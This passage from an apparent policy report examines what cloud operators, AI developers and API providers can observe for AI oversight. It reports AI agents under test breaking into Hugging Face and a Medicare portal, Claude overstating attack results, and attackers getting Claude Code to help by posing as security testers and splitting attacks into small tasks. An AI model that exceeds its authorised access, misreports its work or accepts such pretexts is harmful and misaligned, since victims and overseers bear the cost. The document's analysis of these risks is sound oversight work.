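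A loose upper bound is enough for the operator's first task, ruling customers out. A customer who rented 500 H100s for ninety days can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations on those machines, however efficient the software. The operator can then spend its time on the remaining customers.

The number of customers left depends heavily on the threshold. At 34% utilisation, a customer can reach the European threshold of 10^25 in ninety days with only about 3,800 H100s. Reaching 10^26 in the same time takes about 38,000, but the industry has grown enough that this was only about 0.25% of the world's stock in January 2026, by Epoch AI's count. The claim that only a few customers are large enough to matter is therefore weaker now than it was in early 2024.

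Heim and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold constantly as the frontier moves. Raising it would keep the list of customers short, but operators would stop looking at training runs of a size that recently counted as frontier.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft used its own business records to investigate a customer. The case concerned surveillance and stored data rather than AI training, but it shows what an operator can establish without reading a customer's content.

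In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft published the results of two reviews, one by its own staff and one by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or its AI technologies to harm people, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that the reviews couldn't cover the ministry's own servers or the government cloud the ministry ran with other providers.

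On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. On 15 August the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the first findings to employees on 25 September. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had looked at business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content at any point. The reviewers found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft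 then disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

Microsoft could establish who the customer was, which services it used, how much storage it consumed and in which country. These facts made the allegation more credible and were enough for the company to act, but they could not show that the stored files were recordings of civilians' phone calls. Microsoft needed the newspaper's reporting for that, and Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

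Some of the consumption records presumably existed in May, when Microsoft reported finding nothing wrong. A large amount of storage in the Netherlands is not suspicious in itself, and the reviewers probably needed a precise allegation to know which records mattered. Similarly, in the Gigabyte investigation, the company's records were useful once journalists had supplied the serial numbers. An overseer who depended on operators' business records would also need a source of leads, such as whistleblowers or customer declarations that operators can check.

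This is Microsoft's own account of a review that was still under way, and outsiders cannot tell from it how thorough the search was. But the company had a commercial interest in finding nothing, so its decision to confirm parts of the report and cut off services is fairly good evidence that its records supported those parts.

An operator's freedom to suspend a customer depends on their contract. AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability, or materially breaches the agreement. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows suspension only on narrow grounds, such as a law enforcement order or a binding demand from a regulator. Large customers can bargain for such protection, so an operator may have the least discretion over the customers that rent the most compute.

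### Confidentiality and trade secrets

A developer might reasonably object that its use of compute is itself a secret, since competitors would like to know how large its next model will be and when training began. Heim and colleagues concede that even some measurements that contain no code could expose details of a customer's data.

They reply in part that oversight would cover only a small number of companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and usually place fewer restrictions on information about companies. This addresses much of the worry about personal privacy, but not companies' worries about trade secrets.

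More relevantly, Heim and colleagues reply that operators already hold most of the records, so keeping them for oversight would give operators little new information. They want operators to state in their terms exactly what they collect and how they use it, and they consider direct access to code and data unacceptable. Their proposal to limit most reporting to suspected violations also protects developers, but it relies heavily on operators to decide what is suspicious. A developer would also have to trust the operator's security, because a longer archive of the developer's compute use is a more attractive target for attackers.

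Contracts can also impose restrictions that don't appear in privacy policies. OpenAI's contract prohibits CoreWeave from trying to derive the "underlying algorithms" of any part of OpenAI's environment. CoreWeave could probably use power readings to tell training from inference without breaking this rule, but it might break it by using network traffic to work out how OpenAI divides a model among its chips. OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that it had.

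CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta also limits what CoreWeave can tell a regulator. Unless the law requires it, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to make statements or provide documents about "Customer Information", which the contract defines as virtually everything CoreWeave obtains in connection with the agreement. The clause's scope is open to argument, because it appears among provisions on security breaches and another clause lets CoreWeave disclose information to the authorities to comply with court orders or deal with fraud and security risks. Still, an operator that volunteered a large customer's usage records would be taking a legal risk, so a voluntary reporting scheme is unlikely to work for the customers that matter most. A government that wants these records should require them by law, since the contracts make exceptions for legal duties.

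Customers will often find out when someone asks for their data. AWS promises to notify a customer of a legal demand for the customer's content unless the law forbids this. CoreWeave has to give OpenAI written notice before accessing or disclosing OpenAI's data, and has to help OpenAI seek a court order protecting confidentiality. These are reasonable safeguards against government overreach, but an investigator who doesn't want to warn a suspect will need an order that prohibits notice.

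Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could use an oversight scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist with intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If customers move to countries with laxer rules, the scheme loses business and information.

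Heim and colleagues suggest that a US operator with customers in allied countries could report to those customers' governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. This might satisfy a customer in France or Japan, but it offers nothing to one whose government is hostile to the United States. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation between rivals will be difficult.

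These proposals all work best when the operator and the developer are separate companies. Some developers own their data centers. Google, for example, can meter its own training runs as accurately as a tenant's, but an overseer would have to rely on the developer's own readings. Other developers have close financial ties to the companies that host them, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from faster progress. They want oversight to include companies that use their own chips, and propose direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly limits on the closest partnerships.

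## AI developers: what they know, what they report and what they miss

An AI developer has records of which models it trained, how well they work and what it plans to do next. A cloud operator can spend ninety days metering the chips the developer uses without learning any of this. The developer's staff chose the training data and the design, saved copies of the weights (called checkpoints) during training, and tested them. They also use new models inside the company before release, and some models are never released.

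Only a developer can report how it divides its chips among projects, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after tests suggested that the model might have advanced cyber capabilities. The share of chips going to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, while allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline. A cloud operator metering the same machines would have seen a small dip in total use, but could not have told that one project had slowed while the others grew.

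### The case for relying on developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to models or their uses. The rules might cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

One argument for regulating AI developers by their spending, rather than by the compute used to train a model, is that compute thresholds pick out the wrong models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator can also measure a company's spending without first deciding whether a failed run or machine-made training data counts towards the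 total.

The other part concerns dangers that don't come from any single model, and that an overseer who monitored only chips and electricity would miss. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such mistakes. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for instance if one is a very capable agent and the other is much weaker but knows unpublished details about biological weapons.

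The public relies on large developers to find out what the newest systems can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "this reliance may be disturbing, for obvious reasons", but they expect it to be necessary for the foreseeable future, even if regulation becomes robust and independent auditing grows far beyond its present capacity. They also warn against making a dangerous capability the trigger for legal duties, since developers would then have a reason not to look for one. Regular reports from every large developer would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because a company that finds something alarming would still have to publish it.

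The developers have made similar arguments. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal law by August 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and that a law would stop them from withdrawing the frameworks.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report should let an outsider "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all of the developer's information. This is a good standard, but only someone with all of that information can tell whether a report meets it.

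### What the law makes developers disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows it will. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply with the Act's other duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and what they have done about them, and the public may see only a summary.

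American states have emphasized publication more. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as putting transparency first to build the evidence for later regulation. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models, every three months by default.

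New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow much the same pattern, with different deadlines and safeguards:

| Law | In effect from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Annual independent audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Depends on severity | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | No | Yes |
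| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, from January 2028 | Yes |

The American deadlines come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* for California, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* for New York, and the software vendor Airia for Illinois. California's office will publish only an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports, starting in 2027.

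The state laws require developers to report little about training compute. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what a California transparency report must state: the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The report need not state how many operations went into training, so state officials who wanted that number would have to ask for it or get it from the EU.

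Even when a developer must count its operations, the counting rules leave it some choice. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises earlier recommendations that would let a developer count only the final training run from start to finish, leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches. Under those recommendations, a developer could omit a large part of its work from the total without making a false statement.

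### Facts and judgements

Some of what developers publish is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a framework exists and when a model came out, and outside testers can confirm whether they took part in an evaluation. Other researchers can repeat many of the tests if they have access to the model. It may also be possible to check reported compute against cloud records.

A developer's most important statements are judgments, which outsiders can dispute but can't settle by looking up the answer. When a developer concludes that the remaining risk is low, it is judging that its tests brought out everything the model can do, that its safeguards will hold and that it has thought of the right threats.

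Outside testing still requires judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of software tasks in June and warned that the result depended heavily on METR's own analytical choices. METR could at least explain those choices, and a reader with no stake in the product can weigh them.

Most public evidence comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. A card is good evidence of what the developer tested, and it is especially credible where it admits a weakness, since the company had no commercial reason to invent one. It is poor evidence about anything it leaves out, and cards differ a great deal in what they cover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card lacks many things found in Anthropic's. OpenAI may not have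 run a missing test, or may have run it without publishing the result.

Claims about progress have the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", as it had promised a year earlier. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. OpenAI may well have met its target, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had.

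### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned late

The claim that developers know everything did badly in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

- 12 May: the behaviour that led to the attack first appears in OpenAI's records.
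- Late May: one of OpenAI's internal teams notices signs of it.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue.
- 11 to 13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 19 July: another alert leads OpenAI to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI says so publicly.

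OpenAI therefore reached the right conclusion 69 days after the first record, and the victim had publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reported from a later OpenAI presentation that the company learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have noticed strange activity on its own network without knowing what other systems that activity had reached.

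This was not the only delay. In August OpenAI learned that its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. These dates don't show when Anthropic's staff first knew, but the public learned of the earliest cases at least three months after they happened.

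OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the episode later, almost day by day, which no other company could have done. But the people who handled the security response in July were not those who had seen the signs in May, and OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not understand what the signs meant. Gigabyte and Microsoft also held records whose importance they recognised only after something prompted them to look. A developer may not know which precise questions to ask about its own models, even though it is better placed than either of those companies to answer them.

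The main model behind the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring a system card with each release would not have covered it. California's summaries of internal risk might have, and Illinois requires frameworks to address internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The attack is a strong argument for such provisions.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have helped less. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it made the connection, which would meet a 72-hour deadline counted from when the developer understands what has happened. Anthropic proposes counting from an earlier point, when a developer has facts that would lead it to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under that rule, a regulator could at least have argued that the reporting period began with the alert of 27 June.

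It isn't clear whether the attack would have counted as a reportable incident. Anthropic's proposed list, which is close to California's, has four entries: theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and deception by which a model evades its developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The last entry excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. A break-in at another company's servers that hurt nobody might fit the last entry, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't. Legislators should probably add unauthorised access to other people's systems to the list.

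### Partial and self-interested reports

The 2026 incidents came to light late mostly because people inside the companies missed things. Critics also worry that developers will withhold what they do know. A developer decides what to test, writes up the results and profits if customers and officials find them reassuring. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over two years Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for such a standard, so it has reasons to judge the record harshly.

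An honest report can also leave out important events. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They wrote 91 pages on how the agents behaved in that week. The missed signs in May and the alert on 27 June fell outside their remit, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. That account is fairly credible, because OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but an outside investigator might have found more of these signals.

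The developers accept much of this criticism. "Self-assessment is not enough," Anthropic wrote in its June framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already argued that outside assessments help validate a developer's claims and protect against blind spots. There is still disagreement about who the outside assessors should be, what they may see and what they may publish.

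### Auditors

Illinois is so far the only state to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal compliance controls work. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the results.

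No one has carried out such an audit yet, so the case for these audits rests on their design. A review of internal controls seems well suited to catching failures like the one at OpenAI, where a warning reached one team but not another. It is less suited to deciding whether a model is safe. The auditor compares the developer's conduct with the Act and with a framework the developer wrote, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. ARI complains that no American law requires the framework to be adequate to the risks.

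Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a smaller provision that lets developers redact their published documents but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. This may prove useful after an accident, because investigators can then see what the company knew when it published and what it chose to leave out.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives lenient auditors an advantage. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Illinois screens for conflicts of interest but lets the developer choose its auditor.

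### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have produced more than auditors have, because developers have invited them in without waiting for a law to require it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers of a redacted system card don't get.

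METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the unpublished material it had seen: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the updated review anticipated. This is modest but real progress, because an independent reviewer had read the redacted passages.

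The terms of access have varied. METR did its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. This requirement makes the post weaker evidence than one published without OpenAI's approval, even if the staff changed nothing.

Evaluators have also complained that they are brought in too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring, so it would benefit from this arrangement, but the dates in the OpenAI case support its argument.

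In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR this access. It explained that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see more than the company publishes and share their reasoned conclusions.

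Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. If "architecture" includes the number of weights, METR can't use the usual rule of thumb to check a training run's compute.

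SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Accenture's staff are honest, a critical report could cost their employer money.

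OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developer, so their findings are unlikely before spring 2027. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

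Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. That seems right. One notable restriction is that Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused, so the public can learn that something is missing but not what it is.

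### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell overseers what nobody thought to put in a report. California protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or dangers from catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Illinois adds requirements for large developers, which must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the employee who reported a concern, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Such a channel might have carried the observations made in May to the people who needed them in July.

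The effect of these protections is harder to judge, because a channel that works well may leave no public trace. In the best-known test of the relationship between staff and outsiders, OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

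Whatever the reason for the firings, an engineer in California who tells an evaluator about a problem may have no protection under SB 53, because an evaluator is neither a regulator nor the employer. Anthropic's June proposal would forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith to the government "or other appropriate recipients". Legislators who expect evaluators to learn from a company's staff should name evaluators among those recipients.

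## Model API providers: what queries show and what they do not

Before a model is released, even its developer can only guess how people will use it. The evidence comes later from users' queries, which go to the model API provider. That provider may or may not be the developer.

### The case for watching at the point of use

Only the API provider has a user's request, the model's answer and the account details in one place. A cloud operator may be able to tell that chips are answering queries, and a bank or social network may later see what the user does with the answers, but none of them sees the requests and answers themselves.

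Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write briefings for a director. In them, the buyer acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply of the goods and explained how to route the goods to a Russian recipient through a third country. The supplier probably saw an ordinary order from that country. An export-control officer would learn much more from the briefings than from the supplier's file.

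Monitoring how models are used also covers dangers that a threshold on training compute misses. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the European and American compute thresholds impose no duties on inference. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation when used, for instance by making many attempts at a problem.

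Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The rating covers whether the technology exists, and Ansari says it holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

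### What one query leaves behind

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find out why a company's server keeps crashing. The provider could have these records of the exchange:

1. **Account:** a name, an email address, an organisation and a means of payment.
2. **Connection:** the network address, the time and technical details of the request, known as metadata.
3. **Prompt:** the engineer's question, plus any earlier messages, attached files and standing instructions that the software sends with it.
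4. **Output:** the model's answer, and often some record of its reasoning.
5. **Tool calls:** requests from the model for the engineer's software to do something, such as run a command. The software usually returns the result in the next query, so the provider sees that too.
6. **Classifier score:** an automatic estimate of how likely the exchange is to break a particular rule. A high score can block the answer or alert staff.
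7. **Review notes:** whatever an investigator concludes, if anybody looks.

A dishonest customer can fake much of the first two with a stolen card, a new email address and a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. Doing this consistently over thousands of accounts is harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

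How far back an investigator can look depends on how long the provider keeps the text. In 2025 OpenAI kept API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, and Google kept those sent to its Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic cut its usual period for API traffic from 30 days to seven that September. It could keep exchanges that its classifiers flagged for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years, so a score could remain after the text had been deleted. Providers revise these terms often, so an investigator needs the version that applied on the day of the query.

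Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider normally doesn't store the text of their conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives. But if the text isn't stored, the provider can't review a conversation when a journalist or victim later raises a concern, or compare queries over time, which many of the cases in this section depended on.

### An espionage campaign seen through its queries

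In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out how large the operation was and banning accounts as they found them.

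Traffic patterns provided some of the most useful evidence. At its peak the group made several requests per second, faster than people could have directed them one by one. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A provider could measure much of this without reading the prompts, but would need to read them to learn who the targets were.

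The transcripts were not a reliable record of how well the attacks had worked, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A provider that counted every success recorded in its logs would have overestimated the damage.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account because it published neither the victims' names nor technical traces that other companies could look for on their networks. Anthropic did notify the authorities and affected organisations, who may have been able to confirm parts of the account privately. It also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude.

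Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and nobody knows how many it missed.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Influence campaigns are easier to check because their operators want people to see the results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group generated comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI's investigators matched ChatGPT's text and images to posts by apparently fake accounts on X.

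The operators had also used ChatGPT to edit internal work reports, which discussed how to build believable personas and avoid detection on Facebook. The social networks could see the personas but presumably not the reports.

X appears to have suspended some accounts connected to the second group without prompting from OpenAI. The suspensions support OpenAI's judgement that the accounts were fake, but they don't show whether ChatGPT wrote their posts or who employed the operators. OpenAI could not establish which institution the group worked for.

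OpenAI's October 2026 report on a Russian campaign in Latin America had better confirmation. The campaign's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one, they claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet had reported that one such event took place, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

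Other claims by the same operators were false. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they said. If it had simply believed their reports, it would have been deceived along with their superiors.

Security companies can also confirm who was behind an account. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), banned accounts overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that infected hotel guests' devices over hotel Wi-Fi, and noted that Microsoft had reported the same method two months earlier.

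In most of these cases, outsiders could confirm that the actor or event was real, but the evidence of AI's role came from the provider's logs. This evidence may be enough to start a criminal investigation, but it is weaker support for claims about how much difference AI made, such as the 80% to 90% figure in the GTG-1002 case, which no outsider could calculate.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

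Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of obtaining over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same behaviour on their own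 platforms.

In a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, by operators connected to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Both figures can be right only if at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but traffic would have had to more than triple from its earlier average. An outsider can't tell whether that happened or whether Anthropic later traced more of May's traffic to Alibaba than it had in June.

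Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had answered similar American accusations about Moonshot in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. It said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none.

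Anthropic's account is specific, and corroboration from other firms makes it more credible. But most of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. The company also competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses these cases to argue for export controls. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could settle much of this dispute.

### Queries but not training?

API providers that offer fine-tuning can observe training as well as queries. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider runs the training on machines it controls and serves the resulting model. The provider therefore has the training data and can work out how much compute the training used.

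These fine-tuning runs are usually small. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. The content of the training examples matters more than the amount of compute, because a customer may be training the model to ignore its safeguards. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove protections inside a model, but that controls on the provider's platform can remain in place.

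When a company distills a provider's model, the provider can see part of that company's training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was still training its own model, so Anthropic learned something about a rival's product before its release.

But the provider can't tell from these queries how large the rival's training run is. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training a model with 500 billion weights on all of them once would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. The rest of the run could be ten or a hundred times larger, and Anthropic would have no record of it.

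Another exception arises when a developer uses an AI agent to manage its training. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. An agent has to read something about a run's settings or progress to do this, and whatever it reads passes through the provider's API. Anthropic could not directly measure SenseTime's chip use, and SenseTime could have given Claude misleading information or stopped using it at any time. Still, providers may increasingly be able to observe other companies' training as those companies hand more of their engineering to agents.

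### When another company hosts the model

Customers can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud platform, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. When the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, it is both the cloud operator and the API provider. It receives the prompts and holds the customer's account and billing records, while the developer supplies the weights.

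In 2025 Amazon told Bedrock customers that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft made a similar promise about OpenAI's models on Azure, where Microsoft monitored for abuse itself and could keep prompts for up to 30 days to do so. A model's developer presumably receives usage totals, since it needs them to calculate its share of the revenue, but it can't search these conversations for misuse as it can on its own service.

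This division protects business customers, who may not want a developer to read their data. It also means that the developer, which best understands the model, may not see how people misuse it. The host has the prompts but generally promises to read customers' content only for limited purposes, so it relies heavily on automated checks.

The reseller networks that Anthropic described in February spread distillers' traffic across its own API and third-party clouds, so neither Anthropic nor any one host necessarily saw a suspicious total. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI laboratories. This should help, though a host can recognise only the patterns it looks for in its own records.

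### Resellers, split work and private models

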